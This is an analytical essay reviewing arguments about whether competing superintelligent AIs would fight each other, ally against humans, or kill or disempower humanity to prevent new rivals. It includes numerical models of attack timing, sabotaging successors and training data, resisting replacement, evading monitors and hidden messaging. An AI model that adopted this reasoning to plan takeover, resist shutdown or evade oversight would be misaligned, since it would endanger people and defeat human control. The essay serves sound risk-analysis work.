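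This conclusion seems hasty. An AI that defends itself gives its rival less cause for revenge than one that tries to destroy it and fails. In this model, a finished defence also blocks every later attack, so the rival could never threaten the leader's survival again. The leader might still want the rival's share of resources or influence, but it would have lost its most urgent reason to strike. That reason would return only if defences became obsolete as rivals improved. This is plausible with software, but it would mean that one successful defence, or one failed attack, would not settle the contest.

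### Unknown positions and many rivals

The cases so far assume that the leader knows it leads. But developers keep secrets, and an AI may not be able to tell how far the others have got. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine an AI that is certain the gap is six months but only 50 per cent confident that it is the one ahead. If it would have a 92 per cent chance of winning as the leader and none as the laggard, its overall chance is 46 per cent, below the threshold in the starting case. If it is behind, it will also have spent its time preparing an attack when the real leader may be about to strike. Both considerations make defence more attractive.

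Having more rivals has a similar effect. To end up as the only power, an AI has to defeat all of them, and it must divide its resources between the attacks. If it has a 0.92 chance against each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all five is 0.92⁵, or about 0.66. With nine rivals it is about 0.47. Each extra rival might also attack it. In this model, a single defence protects against all of them, so defence becomes more worthwhile as the number of rivals grows.

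The figure of 0.66 is correct only if the outcomes against each rival are independent. If five AIs ran on the same cloud company's computers, an attacker might defeat all five by breaking into those computers, or none if it failed to break in. Its chance of total victory would then stay close to 0.92. Having different weaknesses protects the rivals, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise when they discuss how varied the AIs are.

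To keep the calculation simple, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that an AI that survives is equally happy with every outcome in which other powers remain. A real attacker might be pleased to defeat four rivals out of five, especially if the fifth was the weakest or wanted similar things. It might then attack even if it was unlikely to defeat all five.

Even if a leading AI defeated every existing rival in one attack, developers could still build another, so the leader would have to keep attacking or gain control over the people who build AIs.

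### Waiting for better odds

An AI that is not yet strong enough to win might do better to grow first. But other AIs would be growing in number while it waited. An online essay on conflict between hostile AIs captures this dilemma with a very simple model. It assumes that an AI must first take over from humanity and then defeat all the other AIs, each of which has an equal chance of winning the final war:

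chance of final success = chance of takeover / effective number of AIs

The number is called "effective" because the AIs may not be equally strong. If newer AIs are better, each counts as more than one.

Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of taking over today, and that this chance doubles each year until it reaches 100 per cent. The effective number of AIs starts at one and grows 1.5-fold a year. The AI's overall chance is its takeover chance divided by the effective number of AIs. Waiting a year doubles the takeover chance but multiplies the number of AIs by only 1.5, so the overall chance improves by a third. The takeover chance reaches 100 per cent after about 6.6 years. By then there are nearly 15 effective AIs, so the overall chance is about 7 per cent. After that, waiting lowers the AI's overall chance because new rivals keep appearing.

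With the growth rates reversed, so that the chance of takeover grows 1.5-fold a year while the number of AIs doubles, each year of waiting cuts the AI's overall chance by a quarter. Its best option is then to attack immediately, even though it has a 99% chance of failing.

| Years waited | Overall chance if takeover odds grow faster | Overall chance if rivals grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
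| 3 | 2.4% | 0.42% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 6.6 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

The second result does not depend on the starting odds. An AI that began with a 10 per cent chance of success, or a 0.001 per cent chance, would also do best to act immediately, because only the growth rates determine whether waiting helps. So the AIs that improve slowly are under the most pressure to attack early, and most of their attacks would fail. According to the essay, a slow takeover should therefore come with plenty of visible warning, including botched escapes, sabotage and AIs informing on each other.

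Competition can also push a strong AI into taking risks. In the first case, a plan that was ready after three years might have only a 50 per cent chance of defeating humanity. There would be about 3.4 effective AIs by then, so the AI's overall chance of success would be about 15 per cent, twice its chance if it waited for a plan that couldn't fail.

A weak AI's one other option is to slow the arrival of rivals. The essay supposes that in year three it halves its own chance of takeover in order to cut the growth in rivals from 2-fold to 1.2-fold a year. Its own odds then grow faster than the number of rivals. If it waits until takeover is certain, about ten years later, its overall chance is 2 per cent, twice what it would get by attacking on the first day. If the slowdown comes in year six instead, there are already 64 effective AIs, and its best remaining chance is about 0.4 per cent, which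 is worse than attacking at the start. This supports the premise that rivals are easier to stop early, but it also shows that an AI can be too late for prevention to be worthwhile.

The model leaves out the risk that people will discover the AI while it waits. In the first case, waiting raises the AI's overall chance of success by a third each year, so a 25 per cent yearly risk of being caught and shut down would cancel the gain. Any greater risk would make attacking immediately the better choice. Good monitoring could therefore provoke an earlier attack, though the AI would be weaker when it attacked.

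A more serious gap is that the model assigns value only to final victory. Not attacking is worth as little as failing, so an attack with a 1 per cent chance of success can look sensible. If the AI expected to achieve even 5 per cent of what it wanted by working quietly for people, it would be better off doing that. The prediction of a hopeless early attack therefore applies to AIs that have all-or-nothing goals or that expect someone to destroy them whatever they do.

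The essay does assume goals of this kind. Its AIs want to fill the universe with one product, such as paperclips or pencils, so each sees every other as a mortal enemy. But two such AIs could divide the universe between them. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that an AI that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue might settle on 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, according to their strength. Such a deal would give both more reason not to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that deals would hold, because a leader would still gain by attacking after receiving a concession.

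### When the rival is the next version

The number of AIs can also grow without any new developers, and a successor may be a rival to the version before it even if its goal is only slightly different. The same essay describes a hypothetical developer that rewards one version of an AI for blue paperclips and the next for red ones, so the old version gets nothing it wants if the new one wins.

The new version has fewer faults and more training data, and it gets to use any new discovery first. The old version's only advantage is that it came first. In the attack and defence model, a successor still in training has no defence of its own, so the old version might only need to tamper with the training data or hide a fault in the code. It could also try to escape or pass itself off as its successor.

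An AI awaiting replacement may have very little to lose by attacking. If it values victory at 100, failure at 0 and replacement by a version with different goals at 5, attacking has a higher expected value than accepting replacement whenever the chance of success is above 5 per cent. According to the essay, the pressure to attack is likely to be greatest for test versions, because the developer is almost certain to shut them down and replace them with altered ones.

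But most new versions differ from the old more in their capabilities than in their goals. If the old version expected its successor to achieve 90 per cent of what it wanted, it should attack only if its chance of success was above 90 per cent. It might even welcome a more capable successor that shared its goals. Like the rest of the argument, this applies only to an AI that cares what happens after it is gone. A system that just wanted to do its current task well would have no reason to oppose its replacement. Researchers have begun to test how existing models behave when they face being replaced.

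### Whether anyone would get far enough ahead

These calculations all assume that one AI could gain a useful lead. In a reply to Bostrom that Grace published with her post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this would be unusual. He says new technologies normally spread, because an inventor can earn more by selling an invention to the world than by keeping it, and because a small group with a better tool still does less research than everyone else combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

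Another commenter, diegocaleiro, thinks this standard is too high, since an AI could steal what it needed instead of producing it. Christiano answers that others would respond to theft on that scale with force. He thinks others are more likely to seize a dominant company's property than the company is to rob the world without serious consequences. He does allow for one kind of exception, in which AI research suddenly becomes far more valuable than anything else and a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent.

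But Christiano's figure concerns a contest with the whole world. Disabling a few rival AI projects would take much less, at least if governments didn't come to their defence. Grace argues that even if an AI had overwhelming abilities, its maker might sell copies to thousands of customers, who would use them for their own purposes. The AI would then do most of the world's work without being a single agent that could act on its lead.

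Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, updates the case for lasting plurality. He calls a future under a singleton "monotheism" and one with many AIs of roughly equal power "polytheism." He argues that to become a singleton, a leader would need to double its abilities in much less time than its closest rival needs to catch up. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of two months, the leader could be eight times as capable as its rival by the time the rival reached the leader's starting point. If doubling took a year, it would be only about 1.4 times as capable.

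Millidge leans towards the slower possibility. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a short lead would allow only one or two training cycles. Each further gain has also required a disproportionate increase in computing power, and an AI can't build data centres and power stations as fast as it can think. If returns keep diminishing, the follower will narrow the gap. He admits that an AI might learn to improve itself without being retrained from scratch, which would speed up progress considerably.

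Even with a large lead in intelligence, an AI has to turn that lead into control before its follower catches up. Millidge thinks that gaining political office or cornering the market would take too long. Cyberattack would be much quicker, and an intruder could plant small errors in a rival's code or trained model that would be very hard to find. Millidge thinks that defenders generally have the advantage in cybersecurity, especially with AI helping them, but he suspects that a fully developed superintelligence would be very good at breaking in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that the attacker has the advantage. Neither side has direct evidence about a contest between such systems, and in a close race, which side is right could determine whether a singleton forms.

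A leader might not need a decisive attack if it could keep growing faster than everyone else. Millidge takes this possibility seriously because a large AI may not suffer from the quarrels and poor communication that slow down large human organisations. But he argues that its rivals could see it getting too far ahead and combine against it, as players do in strategy games. The leader might be able to beat any one of them but not all of them together. If growth were slow enough for such coalitions to form, he thinks a balance between several AIs could last indefinitely.

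Unlike players in a game, who know the rules and can usually see who is winning, AIs might discover too late how strong the leader was, or fail to agree on what to do about it. A balance of power on Earth could also leave open who controls the rest of the reachable universe. Millidge suggests that an AI could gain most of it by stopping the others from launching self-copying space probes, even if it couldn't destroy its rivals. It might have to enforce the ban for thousands or even millions of years, until its own probes were too well established for anyone to dislodge.

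## If the rivals are AIs, why would humans be attacked?

Even if an AI defeated every other AI, the people who built those rivals could build another one capable of challenging it, though they might be no match for it themselves. So an AI whose main threat is other AIs could still have a reason to attack humans first.

### People as makers of rivals

The best-known defenders of this argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that humanity alone might have no chance against a superintelligence, but warns that "the next superintelligence humanity builds could in principle be a problem". He thinks the first AI would probably find it easier to get rid of people than to protect everything it owned from whatever they built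 next.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die mainly because an AI would use the Earth's resources, rather than because of rivals. Soares's essay first argues that living things contain energy an AI could use, and that the Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the sun to collect its light. Soares then brings in rivals to show that the conclusion is "overdetermined", meaning that either reason alone would be enough. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* describes an AI consuming the Earth for resources as the most likely outcome. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, likewise attributes the danger to indifference. He compares it to people destroying the orangutans' forest for the land, even though most people wish orangutans well.

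An AI that was only worried about new rivals might not need to kill anyone, because it would lose its reason to attack once people could no longer build any. If it wanted the atoms in people's bodies, it would still have a reason to attack after that.

### Ways to stop the next AI

The AI could start by sabotaging particular projects. The essay on conflict between hostile AIs gives the examples of viruses that disrupt AI companies and "accidents" that happen to the most promising developers. Sabotage needs little power, but the AI would have to repeat it for every new project and risk discovery each time.

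Control of chips and data centres would last longer than control of algorithms. A programmer can invent a better algorithm in private, but running a powerful AI takes a lot of computing, which is harder to hide. An AI that owned or monitored the large data centres could ignore most of what people did elsewhere. Its control would weaken if better algorithms let people build a rival with less computing, or if somebody hid a data centre underground.

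People might also restrict an AI's rivals themselves. In the same essay, an AI gets a competitor to carry out an attack that kills a few hundred or a few thousand people before it fails. The frightened public then restricts new AIs but keeps the ones that seem safe, which could include the AI behind the attack. An AI could also support a slowdown that people already wanted for good reasons, which would be much harder to notice.

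A stronger AI could take over decisions about what people may build. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish this kind of permanent disempowerment from extinction, and note that people could lose all influence over the future but still survive and even prosper. They argue that extinction needs its own explanation because people live in many places and circumstances, and some might adapt even to an enormous disaster.

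An AI could keep humans from building a rival superintelligence for a very long time by destroying the industries that make chips, or by killing most people. Either would be a catastrophe. But a few thousand survivors without electricity could not build a superintelligence, so the threat of new rivals does not by itself explain why an AI would hunt them down.

### How much safer killing would make the AI

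Suppose an AI has taken control of nearly everything and is deciding what to do about people. If it leaves them alone, there is a 5 per cent chance that they will build a rival that halves what the AI can achieve, so its expected loss is 2.5 per cent. If it takes control of computing, the chance of a rival falls to 0.1 per cent and the expected loss to 0.05 per cent.

Controlling computing has already removed 98 per cent of the danger to the AI, so killing everyone could at best remove the remaining 0.05 per cent risk. Whether that is worth doing depends on how the risks of each method compare. If an attempt to kill everyone had a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong and losing the AI half the future, that risk alone would cancel the gain.

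Killing humans looks better to the AI if controlling computing is unreliable or uses up too many resources. If those controls only cut the chance of a rival to 1 per cent, the remaining expected loss would be 0.5 per cent, ten times as much as before. If they worked but used up 0.1 per cent of the AI's resources, killing would save that as well. The risk also accumulates. A 0.1 per cent chance in each century adds up to about 1 per cent over a thousand years and nearly 10 per cent over ten thousand, although a new rival would probably do less damage to an AI that had been growing all that time.

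Soares thinks milder methods would compare badly because, as he says in a footnote, killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt to build a competitor while they try to defeat the monitoring. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. A commenter on the essay replies that several superintelligent AI guards for every living person would take few resources compared with the energy people need to stay alive, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's total resources. The guards would use the same technology the AI had already spread everywhere else.

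The commenter has the stronger argument if the AI is as powerful as Soares supposes, since an AI that can take the sun apart can presumably watch a few billion people. But Soares might be right about an AI that has only just gained the upper hand and has few robots and patchy surveillance.

The estimate that the first AI would lose half the future also rests on a guess about the rival's goals. If people built the second AI in much the same way as the first, it might want similar things, and the first AI would lose less by sharing with it. The loss also depends on how many AIs there are. A single AI that acquires an equal might have to give up half of everything. But if five equal AIs already hold a fifth each, adding another would cut each share to a sixth, a loss of about 3 per cent of the whole. With a 5 per cent chance of this happening, each AI's expected loss would be only 0.17 per cent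 of the future, and each would prefer to leave the work of preventing it to another AI.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives little weight to this difference. The book's story has a single AI, Sable, and *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* argues that it hardly matters to people whether one AI or a group carries out a plan to gain power at their expense. That may be true of the outcome once such a plan exists, but an AI that already has several equals has less reason to attack people for fear that they will build another.

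### What it would cost to spare people

In the discussion below Soares's essay, Paul Christiano guessed that by killing everyone, an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. Most of what it would lose by sparing people would come from delay, because building as fast as possible would ruin the climate people need. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year, which is trivial for a project that could last billions of years.

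Christiano argued that an AI would spare people if it cared about them even very slightly, and kill them if it disliked them very slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting strangers they will never meet or honouring gods they don't believe in. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, rather than 99 per cent.

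This argument is stronger against the resource motive than against the fear of rivals. In the example, once the AI controls computing, sparing people still carries a risk equivalent to losing 0.05 per cent of the future, or one part in 2,000. An AI willing to give up at most a millionth of the future to keep people alive would still kill them, because that risk is 500 times as large as the most it would give up.

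Christiano expects the remaining danger to be much smaller. He says even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Even if the AI lost half the future to that trouble, the expected loss would be less than one part in two billion. The same AI would then spare people, since it would be willing to give up at least 2,000 times as much to do so. So the disagreement about whether a little kindness would be enough is partly about how well an AI could police people.

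An AI can also lose more by sparing people when it has rivals. If two AIs are racing for control, the one that moves a few days sooner may get a much larger share, so a delay that would be trivial for a lone AI could be ruinous. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, and that people would die mainly because an AI needed speed or their resources to win. Soares replied that he expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep such contests short.

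### Would an AI care even a little?

Christiano thinks it is plausible that an AI would have some slight preference about the civilisation that made it. He says that the process that forms an AI's preferences seems messy, and that he knows of no believable account of AI psychology that would let us be confident the AI would not care at all.

Yudkowsky disagrees. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he accepts that an AI would need to care about people only a tiny amount to spare them, but he thinks making it care a tiny amount is as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to making an old operating system occasionally behave like Windows 11, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

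The comparison assumes that concern for people is no use unless it is complete. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, supports this assumption by arguing that an AI's wish to preserve people would interact with everything else it wanted. Humans who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI might similarly want to edit people before preserving them. Or it might grant people's wishes without safeguards, until someone wished for the end of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares call these illustrations and do not predict any of them.

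An AI worried about rivals could alter people so that they had no interest in building AIs. They would then pose no threat to it and take few resources to keep alive. The AI might regard this as a kindness, but many people would regard it as a form of death. Soares says that if an AI replaced humanity with an improved copy, he would not count humanity as spared. Some of the dispute about whether AIs would kill everyone is therefore about what counts as survival.

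Another commenter suggests that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, without special fondness for people. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if none existed, but it would leave existing humans alone. This avoids some of the trouble with wishes, since the AI wouldn't be trying to improve anyone's life. It would still have to decide whether permanent surveillance or a ban on AI research crossed a boundary.

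### Trade and fear of punishment

Soares doubts that ordinary trade would protect people for long from an AI that cared nothing for them, because a sufficiently capable AI could take a person apart and make a better trading partner from the same atoms. The horse population fell when people invented the car, and many of the remaining horses survive because people like them. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* similarly argues that an AI that wanted interesting minds to study could probably build more interesting ones than ours.

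*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future superintelligence, offers a more cautious reason for an uncertain AI to hold off on destroying humanity. The AI might later discover a use for people, and bringing them back could take more resources than preserving them would have. The revived people would also be less likely to trust it. However, an AI could keep the option open by storing the information needed to recreate people, which would also prevent them from building a rival.

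Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also commented on Soares's essay, placed some weight on a stranger kind of trade. Beings elsewhere in the universe might value human survival, and an AI might cooperate with them without ever meeting them because it assumes that agents who reason alike will treat each other's interests alike. Christiano mentioned a related possibility, that powerful beings simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity and reward the ones that behave well. An AI that could not rule this out would risk losing that reward if it killed people.

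Whether this incentive protects people depends on its size. Suppose the AI thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that it was in such a test, and that passing would be worth 10 per cent of the future to it. Sparing people would bring an expected gain of 0.01 per cent, too little to outweigh a remaining danger of 0.05 per cent. That gain would be more than enough if policing worked as well as Christiano expects. Soares said the theory behind this sort of cooperation had looked like nonsense whenever he tried to examine it closely, though he did not claim to be certain that people would get nothing.

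Greenblatt first estimated that a misaligned AI that took over would have a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people, and that if it did, it would have a two in three chance of killing everyone. Together, these put the chance of extinction at about 33 per cent. He called these estimates extremely rough and later lowered them to perhaps a 40 per cent chance that more than half of all people would die and a 20 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent would. He also wrote that it would be insane to rely on any of this or to think it made the situation acceptable.

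### Avoiding people instead

An online essay that draws on evolutionary biology and game theory argues that even a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Ethiopian wolves, for example, walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimmers mostly move away. The essay points out that greater ability makes both attack and avoidance easier, so we can't predict from an AI's power alone which it would choose. It adds that weaker groups often retaliate effectively when they have nothing left to lose, which makes wiping them out increasingly harmful to the attacker.

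The essay usefully corrects the assumption that an AI would fight whenever its interests differed from ours. But its comparisons are mostly to creatures, such as jellyfish, that could never threaten the stronger side's position, so they tell us little about a weaker side that might build an equal. Leaving Earth might not protect an AI either, because a new superintelligence could leave too. The essay also acknowledges that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species.

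An AI that has not yet taken control could avoid a fight by letting people stay in charge. Carlsmith considers how much it would lose by doing so and asks whether value is "fragile", meaning that a future shaped very intensely by one agent's values would be worth little to an agent with slightly different values. If it is, a misaligned AI might find a future run by humans almost worthless, just as humans would dislike one run by the AI.

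But the AI might get most of what it wants from a small share of the world. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that can achieve 99 per cent of the value available to it with very few resources, and needs whole galaxies only for the last 1 per cent. If people reliably let it have those resources, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should attack only when its chance of success is above 99 per cent. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power could make an AI's situation more like this one.

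People who stayed in charge would keep building AIs, and a later one might take the share of power promised to the first. A 5 per cent chance of this would cut the value of peace in Carlsmith's example from 99 per cent to about 94 per cent, and the AI would then attack if its chance of success were above that. A promise to share power would reassure the AI more if it also covered the AIs people built later.

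### While AIs still need people

Early on, an AI would have a much simpler reason not to kill people: it would need them to operate power stations, repair data centres and make chips. The Spectator's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book reports their view that a new superintelligence would probably need humans to function at first. According to Shortform's (2025) summary of a podcast interview, Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid giving people a reason to shut it down until it can sustain itself.

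An AI that depends on humans risks much more by killing them. If killing everyone had a 1 per cent chance of leaving the AI without power or spare parts, and it would then lose the whole future, its expected loss would be 1 per cent of that future's value. That is 20 times the 0.05 per cent it would gain by removing the last danger of a rival. Dependence also makes the milder methods harder. An AI can't wreck the chip factories if it needs their chips, even though the same factories supply the people who might build its replacement.

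An AI in this position needs electricians far more than it needs AI researchers. If it acted against anyone, it would gain most from disrupting a few laboratories or influencing the officials who regulate them, and it could do much of this through human intermediaries. Hiscott recounts that Yudkowsky and Soares expect early AIs to pay, persuade or blackmail people into acting for them. They mention Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. It asked for money to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

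Robots that could run the power stations and factories would remove this protection. They would not immediately let the AI police people almost perfectly and with few resources, as Christiano imagines, and he thinks a weak AI is more likely than a very powerful one to find killing most people the easiest way to win. The fear of new rivals would therefore be most dangerous after an AI stopped needing human workers but before it could reliably watch everyone. That period might be short if the same robots could also serve as guards.

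## Would rival AIs fight each other or join forces against humans?

An AI that wanted to overpower humanity would find it easier with help from other AIs, even ones whose goals conflicted with its own. The partners would have a common enemy, but each would know the others might turn on it afterwards.

### The temptation to strike first

The online essay that models how long an AI should wait before attacking also considers an alliance of this kind, in which two AIs plan to defeat humanity together and then fight each other for control of the world. Until then, each can either wait and grow stronger or strike its partner. The table gives each AI's percentage chance of final victory, with A's chance first.

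| | B strikes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A strikes | 20 : 20 | 51 : 10 |
| A waits | 10 : 51 | 50 : 50 |

If B waits, A has a 51 per cent chance of victory by striking and a 50 per cent chance by waiting. If B strikes, A has a 20 per cent chance by striking too and only a 10 per cent chance by waiting. A therefore does better to strike whatever B does, and so does B. Both strike and end up with a 20 per cent chance, although they could have had 50 per cent each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Their chances add up to 100 per cent only if both wait, so if both strike, there is presumably a 60 per cent chance that humanity or other AIs win.

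An AI gains only one point by betraying a partner that does not attack. If a surprise attack gave A 49 points instead of 51, neither AI would have a reason to break a truce that it trusted. The truce would still be fragile, because an AI would do better to strike if it thought the chance of its partner striking was greater than 1 in 11.

Repetition could make cooperation much easier. Suppose the numbers were amounts of some resource that the AIs could win repeatedly, and that an AI that struck once would never be trusted again. The AI that struck would gain one point now but lose 30 in every later round, because both would then keep striking. Keeping the truce would be worthwhile if the chance of each further round was above about 3 per cent. Repetition might therefore prevent small betrayals, such as stealing a partner's computing time, but it can't prevent a strike that destroys the partner,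 because there would be no later round.

Retaliation helps if the victim can survive to carry it out, perhaps from a hidden copy. An outside enforcer would help more. Suppose it took 11 points from any AI that struck. Against a patient partner, an AI would then get 40 points for striking and 50 for waiting. Against an aggressive one, it would get 9 for striking and 10 for waiting, so both AIs would wait. According to the essay, they probably couldn't find an enforcer, because only another AI would be strong enough, and that AI would want to destroy them both.

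The essay also expects most alliances to break up because their members differ. An AI that grows slowly has a reason to attack a faster partner before falling too far behind. An AI whose goal requires living humans would have to sabotage a plan to kill everyone. Any member could win people's trust by informing on the others. A group that shared its knowledge and destroyed AIs that refused to join might do better.

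### The argument for an alliance

Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, predicts that AIs with conflicting goals would join forces against humans. He therefore doubts that people could stay safe by making AIs supervise each other.

Ruthenis's most ambitious argument is that superintelligent AIs would come to reason in nearly the same way, because some methods of reasoning are better than others. Each could then predict the rest by examining its own thinking. An AI that decided to cooperate could expect the others to do the same, so they could conspire without discussing it. Ruthenis compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when the police question them separately. A third criminal, who doesn't know them, tells a different story and gets caught. Humans would be in the third criminal's position,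 since they can't reproduce a superintelligence's reasoning.

This would change the calculation in the table. If A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B will make the same choice, waiting is worth 42 to A (80 per cent of 50 plus 20 per cent of 10), while striking is worth only about 26. Hammond and colleagues note that Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in 1983 and that some decision theorists defend it. Its critics reply that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A should still strike.

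Even if superrationality is correct, two AIs that reason equally well can choose differently because they have different goals and opportunities. Two excellent chess players think alike in many ways, but each still tries to win. The copies in Anthropic's experiment sabotaged each other despite their similarity, though they were far from superintelligent.

Ruthenis also expects superintelligent AIs to learn how to specify their own values precisely and to check each other's values by reading the code. They could then build a successor whose goal was a weighted sum of all their goals, and give it everything they owned. People could not safely join the deal because they could not tell whether the successor had their values. One of the AIs could teach them how to check, but that AI would then have to share the future with one more party.

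Choosing the weights would be hard, because a successor that gives weight to both AIs' goals may still pursue only one. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants pencils, and a paperclip takes the same resources to make as a pencil. A successor that valued each paperclip at 0.6 and each pencil at 0.4 would make only paperclips, since they would always be the better use of resources, and B would get nothing. To protect itself, B would have to insist that the successor spend a fixed share of resources on pencils, or that each extra paperclip count for less than the one before.

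Each AI would also be tempted to tamper with the successor during construction. Ruthenis thinks they could handle this, since humans sometimes agree on treaties, and he suggests that cryptography might let them approve the successor only if it had the agreed values. But he accepts that they couldn't build it while humans were still in the way. Only a promise would therefore hold the alliance together during the fight against humanity, when a surprise attack would be most tempting. The technology is also a long way off. Hammond and colleagues describe research on agents that read each other's code as promising but mostly theoretical, with no practical applications yet.

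### Who gets to negotiate

Ruthenis thinks these arguments are plausible but unnecessary. He argues more simply that powerful parties can communicate with each other faster and more fully than with weaker ones. This gives them more chances to make offers, answer objections and protect their interests, so the final agreement favours them. He gives the example of oligarchs who hate each other but still exploit the same population.

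He illustrates this with a story about a tribe whose land attracts two rival industrial nations. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so a member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, but the two nations' representatives meet much more often with each other than with him, and they understand each other's hints. The nation he approached uses his offer as a bargaining chip. The other nation works out what is happening and makes a better offer, and the two agree to cheat the tribe.

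The story shows how people could lose a negotiation even if the AIs had no loyalty to one another. But it assumes the AIs can talk freely. Developers could limit their contact, although language models have already slipped some hidden messages past monitors. A commenter on the essay adds that software services often handle one request at a time and then forget it. An AI might assess a hospital patient's treatment for the next five minutes and, milliseconds later, the safety of a building, without knowing who sent either request. It would have little opportunity to plot, but this protection disappears if developers let it keep memories, exchange messages with other AIs, and work on long projects.

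Ruthenis also assumes that none of the AIs cares about people. A commenter argues that many would be partly aligned and would naturally unite around human interests, because that is what they would have in common. The commenter compares them to the Allies in the Second World War, who could rally around democracy. AIs that cared nothing for people might form an opposing bloc, but they would have less to unite them and would probably fight each other if they won. The commenter notes that colonising nations often fought each other too.

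Ruthenis answered that plenty of people hold the view he was attacking, though he conceded it wasn't the strongest version. The commenter's version gives humans a better chance, but it requires the partly aligned AIs to be strong enough to affect the outcome and to care enough about humans to turn down good offers from the other side.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest in their draft, *The Polarity Problem*, that even if most superintelligent AIs were misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. Small states usually have something to offer their allies, such as territory or votes. People could offer access to computers and electricity, but only while they controlled them. People might also find allies whenever one AI was about to defeat everyone else. In a scenario from the essay with the payoff table, the other AIs help humanity bring down the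 leading AI, then do the same to the next leader.

### Why two sides might fight when a deal would be better

The payoff table takes the rewards for fighting and waiting as given. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a more general theory of why wars happen, drawn from the work of political scientist James Fearon, to war between AIs and humans. The theory can also be applied to war between two AIs.

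Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1 in total. A has a chance *p* of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources. On average, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side expects 0.4 from fighting. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than war. The range of possible deals is as wide as *d*, so the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a bargain.

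This is why war needs explaining even between parties with opposite goals. Hammond and colleagues call an outcome in a partly competitive situation conflict if one side could have done better without another doing worse. The 20 : 20 result in the payoff table is an example. Goldstein identifies three reasons why AIs and humans might fail to make a deal: private information, shifts in power, and the lack of an obvious dividing line to agree on.

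Private information can lead to war by making two sides disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each expects to get 56 per cent of the original resources by fighting. No division can give both of them that much. Goldstein expects AIs and humans to disagree about their chances more than human enemies do. Nobody can convert an AI's benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between AIs and humans to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently, and many people may assume that an AI could never be a serious opponent.

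Two AIs would have no record of past wars to consult. They might interpret the available evidence in similar ways, but they could still bluff about their strength. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A would have a 30 per cent chance of beating a strong B and a 70 per cent chance of beating a weak one, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. A strong B would refuse any offer below 56 per cent of the resources, while a weak B would accept 24 per cent.

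If A offers 0.56, B accepts either way and A keeps 0.44. If A offers 0.24, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.76, but a strong B goes to war and leaves A with 0.24 on average. The low offer is worth 0.50 to A on average, which is more than 0.44, so A makes it and runs a 50 per cent risk of war. Neither AI has miscalculated. B could avoid the war by proving that it was strong, but saying so isn't enough because a weak B would make the same claim.

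Hammond and colleagues point out that bargaining failures of this kind come from the parties' incentives, so making AIs more capable won't necessarily prevent them. However, AIs might have better ways of proving their claims. An AI could let a rival inspect its code, or agree to reveal a secret only if guaranteed that this would not leave it worse off. But an inspection might also show the rival how to attack. Humans would find inspection even less useful, because they understand little about how present AI systems make decisions.

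**Shifts in power.** A deal can also fail because one side will soon be stronger and could demand better terms. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight today but will have only 30 per cent after B's next upgrade. If A fights now, it expects 0.56 of the resources every year from now on. If it waits, B can insist on at least 0.56 from next year, which leaves A with no more than 0.44. To compensate, B could offer A everything this year. That would be enough if only one or two more years mattered, but not if four or more did. With four or more, A would attack even though both sides knew the odds exactly and would have preferred a lasting deal.

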